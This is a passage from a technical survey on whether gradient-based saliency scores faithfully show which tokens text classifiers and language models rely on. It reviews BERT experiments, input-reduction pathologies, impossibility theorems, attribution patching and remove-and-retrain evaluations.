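In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) used gradient scores to look for ratings that occur naturally in reviews. They took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, of which 245 contained a numerical rating. They kept the five tokens with the largest gradient norms in each review, then used a program to sort the reviews into five groups with similar top tokens. In one group, the leading tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of the reviews contained a rating. Grouping the same reviews by their average embeddings, or by BERT's final vector for the classification token, produced no group with ratings in more than 16% of its reviews.

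However, the group contained only half of the reviews with ratings. In most of the others, at most one digit ranked in the top five. The gradient norm may have missed ratings that BERT was using, or BERT may have classified those reviews from words like "awful" and barely used the rating. Researchers could tell these explanations apart if the rule had been planted, because they would know what the model must have used. Ebert and colleagues conclude that patterns in real data are subtler than planted ones and don't determine the label.

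### Tests on language models that generate text

The case for gradient scores has broadened since 2025, because several teams have tested them on language models that generate text. In these models, the scores measure how much each earlier token affects the prediction of the next one.

Liu and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, each with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, on two tasks with 1,000 passages each. In the first task, the models predicted the last word of a story passage, chosen so that predicting the word requires clues from many sentences. In the second, they predicted the last word of an English translation, given the German original and the translation so far. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, and combined the resulting falls in the log-probability of the correct word into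 one number.

The plain gradient norm, taken from the correct word's logit, easily beat random choice. For the smallest LLaMA model on the stories, removing the tokens with the largest norms produced a combined fall of 1.30, compared with 0.26 for random tokens. Across all twelve pairs of model and task, the fall was three to six times as large as for random tokens. So in these models too, large gradients identify tokens whose removal matters.

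The plain gradient norm beat both integrated gradients and an unsigned version of gradient-times-input in six of the twelve comparisons, and lost to at least one of them in the other six. Liu and colleagues' main result, a significant win in ten of the twelve, comes from two new scores. One is the gradient norm for the direction in which the model's whole list of predicted probabilities is most sensitive, and the other is the gradient norm for a measure of the model's confidence. Neither uses the correct word, so it's surprising that they were better at finding the tokens that support it. The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of their three scores for each model and task and compared it with the better of two rivals.

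The advantage over random choice also depends on how one removes a token. When Liu and colleagues replaced embeddings with a padding token's embedding instead of zeros, the methods ranked much the same for LLaMA and Qwen. But for the smaller Gemma model on the stories, the gap between the plain norm and random choice shrank from 1.64 versus 0.42 with zeros to 0.80 versus 0.63 with padding.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, tested the first-order approximation more directly. They wanted to shorten the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, so they needed to know which tokens the answer depends on. For exact removal, they set a token's internal numbers to zero and ran the model again. They compared this with a version of gradient-times-input that uses the numbers inside the network's layers instead of the embeddings.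 On school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, the two methods agreed on 72% of the top 30% of tokens, compared with 30% expected by chance, and on 81% of the top half.

They also gradually shrank a token's numbers to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the straight-line prediction. Among the tokens and layers with the largest effects, the median fall stayed within about 10% of the prediction. This is encouraging because setting the numbers to zero is a large change. However, the check covered only eight pieces of reasoning, and individual errors could still be large.

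These results support multiplying the gradient by the model's numbers, the score that failed on BERT. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on shortened reasoning for the same kind of problem. Choosing tokens by the gradient norm alone, at a single layer, lowered accuracy five to seven times as much as choosing them by the researchers' own score. But that score also combined many layers and included a second measure of importance, so the comparison doesn't show that using the norm caused the larger drop.

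Gradient norms did better in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, where Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or comes straight from the prompt, for instance from a misleading hint. They added up the gradient norms for the tokens in the prompt and in the reasoning, then compared the shares. As an outside check, four other language models judged how often the reasoning openly acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The figure was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

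The gradient shares put the two models in the same order as the outside check, with Qwen's answers depending more on its reasoning. A measure based on blocking the model's access to its reasoning put them in the opposite order. This suggests that gradients can succeed where a more direct intervention fails, but with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. Also, the outside check measured whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, which isn't quite the same as whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

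Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested gradient scores on classification with seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest gradient scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. They compared the result with those from 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens with the highest scores preserved its prediction better than 97.2% of the random sets did. They still beat 90.1% when the other tokens were replaced with words from other examples instead of deleted. On long IMDB reviews, the highest-scoring tokens beat between 68% and 92% of random sets for four of the seven models.

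They also tested the original BERT. On IMDB, gradients did best of the four methods and were significantly better than random choice for 57.4% of reviews, compared with 33.2% for attention and none for LIME or integrated gradients. On the short SST-2 reviews, gradients were not significantly better than random for any sentence, and the best method, LIME, was significantly better for only 11.4%. This may partly reflect the test, since a fifth of a 19-word sentence is only about four words, which may not mean much to a classifier out of context. But when all other words were deleted from these short reviews, five of the seven newer models also did worse with the words the gradient chose than with a typical random set.

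## The case that gradient scores mislead

The gradient norm can fail completely in the simplest kind of text classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up the embeddings of all the words in a review and takes a weighted sum of the result:

$$f = w \cdot (e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n)$$

A positive $f$ means a positive review. The gradient of $f$ with respect to any word's embedding is $w$, so all words have the same gradient norm. With $w = (2, 1)$, the review "superb but slow" might look like this:

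| Word | Embedding | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 |
| but | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| slow | (−1, −1) | 2.24 | −3 |

The output is 2, and gradient-times-input splits it exactly into the three words' contributions. Removing "superb" lowers the output by 5 and removing "but" changes nothing, yet the gradient norm ranks all three words equally. The tie can also occur in a nonlinear classifier. If a network sums the embeddings before doing anything else with them, every word has the same gradient, however many layers follow, because those layers receive only the sum.

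BERT doesn't work this way, and in the planted-token tests its gradient norms were much better than gradient-times-input at finding the tokens that mattered. A defender can also say that the tie is correct as a measure of fragility. If a typo shifts a word's embedding by $\delta$, the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ whichever word it is, so the three words are equally fragile even though one of them contributes nothing. But under this defence, the norm can measure how fragile a word is without measuring how much the classifier relies on it.

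### Similar outputs, different slopes

Two functions can have almost the same values everywhere and very different slopes. Take a smooth function $f(x)$ and add a small, fast ripple:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) + 0.01 \sin(10{,}000x)$$

The values never differ by more than 0.01, but the slopes differ by up to 100. Two classifiers that differed in this way would give nearly every review the same label, yet their gradients could rank a review's words in unrelated orders. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out, because the loss depends on the model's outputs for the training examples and not on the slopes there. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) that gradients can highlight irrelevant words while a model's predictions stay nearly the same.

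The usual reply is that nothing in ordinary training encourages such a ripple either, and that BERT's gradients would not have found planted tokens so reliably if training had produced one. That is evidence about particular models, and it doesn't guarantee the same for others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that standard training doesn't encourage a model to be roughly linear over a change as large as removing a word, and that a user may have no way to tell whether it is.

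Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, so they stand to benefit if methods for explaining ordinary models fail. As an alternative, they propose training a model on texts with masked tokens, so that masked text resembles its training data, and then scoring each token by masking it.

### Removing words until almost none are left

If low-scoring words are unimportant, removing them should leave the words that matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using SQuAD, SNLI and VQA. In SNLI, the model labels a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither, and in VQA it answers questions about images. They scored each word of the question or hypothesis by gradient-times-input, removed a low-scoring word, rescored the rest and repeated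 this as long as the prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest version, they tried removing each of several low-scoring words at every step.

The models kept their predictions with an average of only 2.27 words left for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. Their confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. For example, when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

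People could not do the same. On SQuAD, their F1 score fell from 80.6 with full questions to 31.7 with reduced ones. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced question next to one with the same number of words removed at random, people preferred the reduced question only 53.7% of the time.

Another SQuAD question shows how this happens. The passage says the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The lowest-scoring word was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still answered "Stanford University", and its confidence about where the answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. That confidence was 0.93 when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" Removing "Where" finally lowered it to 0.40, but the answer didn't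 change.

The low gradient score for "Broncos" was correct, because the model gave the same answer without the word. It looks wrong because "Broncos" is the word a reader needs most. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the score was faithful but not plausible. Feng and colleagues also blame the model rather than the scoring method. They report that leave-one-out would have selected the same words for removal, so the first-order approximation wasn't at fault.

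The fragments may even contain evidence the models really use. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a different network, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them, which would be surprising if the fragments worked only through quirks of the first network. SNLI hypotheses are known to contain word patterns that reveal the label without the premise, and a model could rely on those patterns even if a person finds them meaningless.

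The scores reveal little about groups of words, and this does count against them. The scores for the full Tesla question give no reason to expect that "did" was enough by itself.

### Overconfidence and a partial remedy

Feng and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for putting nearly all its probability on the correct answer, but never teaches it to give low-confidence predictions on a fragment such as "did", which no training example resembles. They got similar results with versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training, so training for too long was not the cause.

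They then trained the models further on both full and reduced inputs, maximising

$$\sum_{x} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers to full inputs $x$. The second rewards uncertainty about the reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$, since the entropy $H$ is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

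Accuracy on full inputs barely changed, and the models now needed more words to keep their predictions: 4.97 for SQuAD, 2.20 for SNLI and 2.87 for VQA. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People also did better on most of the new reduced inputs:

| Human score | Full input | Reduced, before | Reduced, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
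| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |

Extra training on randomly shortened inputs had no such benefit. The scoring method stayed the same, so the improvement supports the view that the models caused most of the problem. But on SNLI the gains were small, and the score for "neither" fell slightly.

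### One edit can reorder the scores

Feng and colleagues also found that the scores themselves can change sharply after an edit that barely affects the prediction. They call this *second-order sensitivity*. It can happen with only two words. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

$$f(a, b) = 2 + 2(2a - 1)(b - 1)$$

With both words present, the output is 2, the slope for $a$ is 0 and the slope for $b$ is 2. If the first word is removed, the output is still 2, but the slope for $b$ is now −2. The first word's score of zero correctly predicted that removing it wouldn't change the output, but not that the second word's score would change sign. This can't happen in a linear model, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

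Feng and colleagues saw something similar with leave-one-out scores for the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" As they repeatedly removed the least important word, "advertisement" went from most important to least important in a single step.

In their 2020 typo experiment, Sun and colleagues recomputed the gradients after every typo, so only the first max-grad typo tests the scores for the original review.

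Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, looked for edits that would change the scores without changing the prediction. They used the same 872 film-review sentences as Sun and colleagues and tested RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They compared the scores before and after each edit by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions and near 0 when they are unrelated. An edit succeeded if the prediction stayed the same and the similarity fell below a threshold.

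Misspellings succeeded for 86.0% of sentences, altering an average of 1.8 words. One changed "astounding" to "astoumding". Synonyms succeeded for 67.1%, different forms of the same word for 39.5%, and deletions of low-scoring words for 32.1%.

The misspelling result is weaker evidence against gradient scores than it seems, because Atmakuri and colleagues misspelled the word with the highest score. If the model no longer recognizes "astounding" and now relies on other words, faithful scores should change. Synonyms and different word forms are a fairer test because they barely change the meaning, although a model may still process "gorgeous" and "resplendent" differently. Atmakuri and colleagues also searched for the edits that changed the scores most, so ordinary edits would probably change them less. They tested integrated gradients, so plain gradients could be more or less stable.

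### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular scoring methods can be no better than guessing. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as an input of all zeros.
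- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over some range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the possible models include ones that behave in any given way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

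Suppose someone wants to use the scores to tell whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Call the worst-case chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of recognising a rising one the specificity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The proof changes the model far from the input, which can give the feature any score without changing what the model does nearby. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls.

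The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, a complete score would be 9, the difference between the output and its value at zero. The gradient is 6, and gradient-times-input, which isn't complete either, gives 18. The proof also relies on changing the function far from the input, which doesn't affect the gradient at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use gradients as a contrast, and argue that they reliably show whether a feature matters for small enough changes.

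How small the distance must be depends on the model. The printed proposition uses one distance for a whole class of models, but it can hold only if each model has its own, because a slope of zero at the input doesn't rule out a sharp bend just beyond it. A typo may well take a word past such a bend.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text, to test whether the scores could predict how a network's output would respond to changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables but were close to guessing on images. The researchers suggest this may be because networks trained on tables are closer to linear, and they note that a user can't know in advance whether a method will work.

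They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. This can take thousands of runs, but testing the effect of removing each word of a 19-word review in turn takes only 20.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a different theorem, with a proof checked in the program Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. If one model relies more on "superb" and another more on "moving", a single ranking of the two words can't be right for both. This matters for finding which words signal a good review in general, but it doesn't prevent a score from being faithful to one trained classifier, which is all the typo experiment needs from gradient saliency.

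### Gradient estimates against direct interventions

The most direct way to test a gradient estimate is to make the change and measure its effect. Since 2025, several teams have done this, mostly by changing numbers inside a network rather than words in the input. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a name. They then copy one internal component's values from one run into the other and record the change in the output. *Attribution patching* estimates that change as $g \cdot \delta$, the same formula used to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another.

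The gradient estimate can be useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.006 between the estimated and measured effects of one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older language model. With different rules for passing importance back through the network, the correlation rose to 0.956. This was the paper's showcase example, so it probably isn't typical, but it shows that the plain gradient missed information that was there.

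Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to its source in five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The true effect is

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a remainder}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Most of the error came from the middle term. The curvature that mattered was in the rest of the network, after the component, and it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself. Because a word's embedding comes before all the layers, estimates for words may be especially exposed to this problem, although Zhang and Wang tested only internal components.

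Zhang and Wang propose computing the second-order term, which takes one extra backward pass. In the earlier film-review example, the straight-line estimate of the loss was 0.60 and the true value was 2.13. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 1.44. Splitting the change into two steps and correcting each one gives 2.08. With five steps, Zhang and Wang cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

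They also suggest using the ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate's size as a warning sign. In the film-review example the ratio is about 1.8, and anything near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. This partly answers the complaint that users can't tell when to trust a gradient. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies a similar idea to words by adding a curvature term to each token's score.

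Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested importance scores on short film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into thousands of separate features. They then trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from these features and scored how important each feature was to the classifier. To measure each feature's real effect, they strengthened it inside the language model and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

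For the nonlinear version of the classifier, a form of gradient-times-input had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effects and −0.03 with their direction, neither statistically significant. Integrated gradients and SHAP had a significant correlation of 0.28 with size but also failed to predict direction. The three methods correlated more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

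Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect, and here the linear version of the classifier did better, but only when the edit added sentiment. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was about 51%, close to chance.

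A defender of gradient scores can fairly answer most of this by pointing out that the scores explained the small classifier, while the researchers measured effects in the language model. Even scores that were perfectly faithful to the classifier could have failed if the two models used different features.

Other recent results are more favourable to gradient scores. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a module to edit a model's internal numbers so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They estimated each edit's importance with integrated gradients, then cancelled edits one at a time to measure their real effects. The median rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Ranking edits by size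 alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. Each comparison used only the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones, which is easier than ranking all of them.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between gradient scores and the average effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation. The correlation was stronger when the data followed a linear pattern.

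Basu and Chakraborty give four examples from film reviews in which Llama 3.1-8B's gradient scores favoured uninformative words. In a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", "a" scored higher than all three adjectives. The researchers also tested seven language models on four tasks by deleting everything except the top-scoring words. In 14 of the 28 model-task pairs, those words preserved the prediction less well than a typical random set. Many of the failures came from high scores for minor words at the start of a sentence.

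Yet the same Llama model's gradients did very well when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The wording of the prompt can also matter. On that task, GPT-2's top-scoring words beat between 14.7% and 68.6% of random sets, depending on which of three prompts the researchers used. However, GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three labels.

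## The case that corruption tests measure fragility and not reliance

Supporters and critics of gradient scores both use tests that damage a text and record what happens to the prediction. Supporters can cite BERT's steep loss of accuracy from a single max-grad typo, while critics can cite film reviews in which a model's top-scoring words, kept alone, preserved its prediction less well than random words. On a third view, neither result shows what a model relies on, because the damaged text is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the model's training data. BERT learned to label film reviews from mostly intact sentences. If it mislabels a review containing the fragments "ins", "pi" and "rd" in place of "inspire", the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar fragments themselves, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which.

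### Why the random typos don't answer the objection

A supporter can reply that Sun and colleagues' random and min-grad typos lowered BERT's accuracy far less than their max-grad typos did. All three conditions used the same kinds of misspelling, so if the misspellings alone had caused the harm, it should have been similar wherever they fell.

This shows that the choice of word matters, but not why. The gradient norm limits the effect of any small change, so ranking words by it selects those where even a meaningless change could do the most harm. Choosing words for their sensitivity and then measuring the effect of disturbing them is therefore nearly circular.

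The same typos have a weak effect on other networks, and min-grad typos in questions do harm. Both results fit the view that corruption tests measure fragility and not reliance, though both also have other possible explanations.

The best-known demonstration of the problem uses images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a classifier that correctly labelled 76.68% of the photographs in a large standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53% on damaged photographs they had not seen before. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed, so missing information alone can't explain the first network's collapse.

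### One trained model and five ways to remove a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of this objection is too weak. They argue that for one trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because replacing certain words changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

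One objection is that a word's measured importance depends on accidents of training. People expect importance to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by how much the model's output changes when the mask token replaces the word. The mask token never appears in the dictionary, so the data doesn't determine the model's output for it. If the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.05. If another training run produces a model that also gives "superb" 0.95 but gives the mask 0.20, the importance is 0.75, although both models learned the same thing about "superb".

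To see how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, including the short film reviews from the typo experiment. They removed the same random tokens in five ways:

- blocking the model's attention to the token
- replacing it with the mask token
- deleting it
- setting its embedding to zero
- filling the gap with likely words from a language model and combining the predictions

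With BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with zeroed embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. Filling in likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words added their own sentiment. All five methods remove the same tokens, so the loss of those tokens can't explain differences this large.

To fix this, the researchers added a damaged copy of every example during training, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On SNLI, accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

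Training on damaged text also changed how important individual words appeared. Using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points after ordinary training and 31.6 after training on damaged text. They attribute the difference to how easily a search can find inputs that push a model to extreme confidence when it hasn't been trained on damaged text. This is relevant to the 2020 experiment because Sun and colleagues' program also searched for the most damaging edit. But a model trained on partial texts also learns to answer from fewer words, so part of the difference on BoolQ may be a real change in what the model relies on.

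### Removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and score every input feature in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each example, say 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set.
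4. Do the same with features chosen at random, and compare the two accuracies.

If the scores identify the informative features, the new model should do worse than one trained on randomly damaged data. Both models were trained on data with gaps, so unfamiliarity with gaps affects neither.

Plain gradients failed this test on three collections of photographs. Removing the pixels with the highest gradient scores lowered the retrained models' accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. Without retraining, the same scores had appeared to work. Squaring the gradients before ranking them made them slightly better than random, so their sign was part of the problem. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each photograph made them much better.

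Hooker and colleagues also used an artificial example to argue for retraining. Each data point had 16 numbers, and only four contained any signal about the label. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, it didn't fall until they started removing the four informative numbers.

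This example can support the opposite conclusion. All 16 numbers shared the same random noise. If one number is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a model can recover the signal by subtracting the second from the first. The model then relies on the second number even though it contains no information about the label. The original model could use the 12 numbers in this way, while a retrained model could cancel the noise using only the other four. Retraining correctly showed that the 12 numbers were dispensable, but it would have hidden any reliance the original model had on them.

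Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the scores. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy holds up, either the removed features were unimportant or other features contained the same information, and ROAR can't distinguish these cases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's results have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the heat maps.

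### Ranking again after each removal

The second possibility is common in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a good score might rank "great" first. A model retrained with "great" masked can still get the label from "liked", so the score looks worse than it is.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, fixed this by ranking the tokens again after each removal. Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, and uses the new model to score the remaining tokens. It then masks another 10%, keeping the earlier masks, and repeats until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should rise to the top of the ranking.

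They sum up the result by comparing two curves. Let $b_i$ be the model's performance at step $i$ with random masking, and $p_i$ its performance when the scores choose the tokens. With $I$ steps, $b_I$ is the performance with everything masked. If $\Delta x_i$ is the extra share of tokens masked between one step and the next, the area score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta x_i\,\big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta x_i\,\big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\big]}$$

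The numerator is the area between the two curves, and the denominator is the area between the random curve and the fully masked level. A score of 0% means the ranking is no better than random, and 100% means it destroys all the useful information at once, so that performance drops straight to the fully masked level.

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% on intact reviews and 50% on fully masked ones. Masking half the words at random lowers accuracy to 80%, while masking the half with the highest saliency scores lowers it to 60%. Using only these three points on each curve, the area between the curves is 10 and the area under the random curve and above 50% accuracy is 25, so the test's score is 10/25, or 40%.

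Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an LSTM on eight datasets, five times each. The results for the two collections of film reviews, in percent, were:

| Way of ranking | RoBERTa, short reviews | LSTM, short reviews | RoBERTa, IMDB | LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 26.1 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 3.1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 18.6 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 28.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 32.5 |

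Their gradient norm differs slightly from Sun and colleagues' because it is the length of a vector with one slope for each token in the vocabulary, not one for each number in the embedding.

The pattern matches the tests with planted rules, where the norm worked well for BERT and poorly for an LSTM. The norm scored higher than gradient-times-input on all eight datasets for RoBERTa, but was far behind it on film reviews for the LSTM. The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the norm's success on BERT-like models as an effect of unfamiliar text. Still, 26.1% is well short of 100%, and integrated gradients did better than the norm on both collections of reviews. But on the hardest of three sets of questions about simple made-up stories, RoBERTa's integrated gradients scored −27.9% and its gradient norm 34.0%.

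Performance tended to fall most when the researchers masked the first 10% or 20% of tokens. They conclude that the rankings are often best for the top 20% of tokens and noisy below that. The pattern was clearest in the made-up stories.

Ranking the tokens again more often also lowered the score. On the hardest story questions, masking about 30 tokens in one step by gradient norm reduced RoBERTa's score to about 65%, while masking only ten, but ranking again after each one, reduced it to about 30%. Sun and colleagues' method had the same advantage.

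### Masks that reveal the label

Retraining creates a new problem, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The researchers score the words in a training example using the gradient for that example's correct label. The positions of the masks then contain information about the label, and the retrained model can learn to use it.

Their example is the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. If 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative reviews contain it, a classifier that uses only this word is right 60% of the time. If "and" also scores highly in positive reviews but not in negative ones, masking removes it only from the positive reviews. This makes the word more informative, because any review that still contains it must be negative. A classifier that learns this gets those 40 negative reviews right, and by calling everything else positive it also gets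 all 100 positive reviews right, for an accuracy of 70%.

Madsen and colleagues saw signs of this leakage in the hardest story questions, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when they masked 60% of the tokens. They argue that leakage can make a good ranking look worse but can't make a bad one look better. Sun and colleagues also used the correct labels to choose words, but their typo experiment avoids the problem because BERT never trained on the misspelt reviews and so couldn't learn where typos tend to fall.

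The larger problem with retraining is that it tests a different model. After losing "great", the new model may learn to use "liked" in reviews where the old one didn't. Recursive ROAR can therefore show how well a scoring method tends to work for a kind of network on a given task, but not whether the scores are right about one particular trained classifier. It is also slow, since every ranking method needs a new model at every masking level.

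### Training one model to accept masks

Madsen and Reddy returned to the problem, with Chandar, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024). Their method, masked fine-tuning, needs no retraining during the test. In each training batch, half the examples stay intact. For each of the others, the program picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The masks don't depend on the label, so they can't reveal it. The researchers then test the same model by masking its top-ranked tokens step by step, ranking again each time.

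Masked fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy on intact text on any of the 16 datasets. With every token masked, an ordinary RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the fine-tuned version did about as well as that baseline. The researchers also checked for unusual values in the model's internal numbers by comparing masked test examples with masked validation examples. Masked text consistently passed this check only after masked fine-tuning, although passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar to the model.

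These are the area scores for the short film reviews, again in percent:

| Way of ranking | Keeps the sign | Ignores the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 187.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 |
| Gradient norm | – | 40.4 |
| Gradient-times-input | −12.2 | 23.5 |

Beam search looks directly for the masking order that does the most damage. At each step, it tries masking each remaining token in turn and keeps the ten most damaging partial orders.

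A score can exceed 100% because the formula takes accuracy on fully masked text as the lowest possible, and a signed ranking can push accuracy lower by masking the words that support the correct label and leaving those that count against it. Masking only "superb" in "superb but slow" leaves a word that favors "negative", while masking the whole review leaves the model to guess. In the earlier three-point example, if a signed ranking brought accuracy down to 10% with half the words masked, the score would be 140%. The same mechanism can push accuracy below chance in the typo experiment.

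This tactic is impossible with the gradient norm, which has no sign. Its 40.4% is best compared with the 54.9% for leave-one-out without signs. Even that comparison favours leave-one-out, because it ranks tokens by masking them, the same operation the test uses. Before normalisation, masking tokens by gradient norm lowered accuracy by an average of 12.2 points more than random masking did, compared with 16.6 for leave-one-out without signs and 56.4 for beam search.

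Signed gradient-times-input did worse than random masking, while signed leave-one-out scored 171.3%. The gap suggests that gradient-times-input's linear estimate was often wrong about which words supported the label, although zeroing an embedding isn't the same as masking a token.

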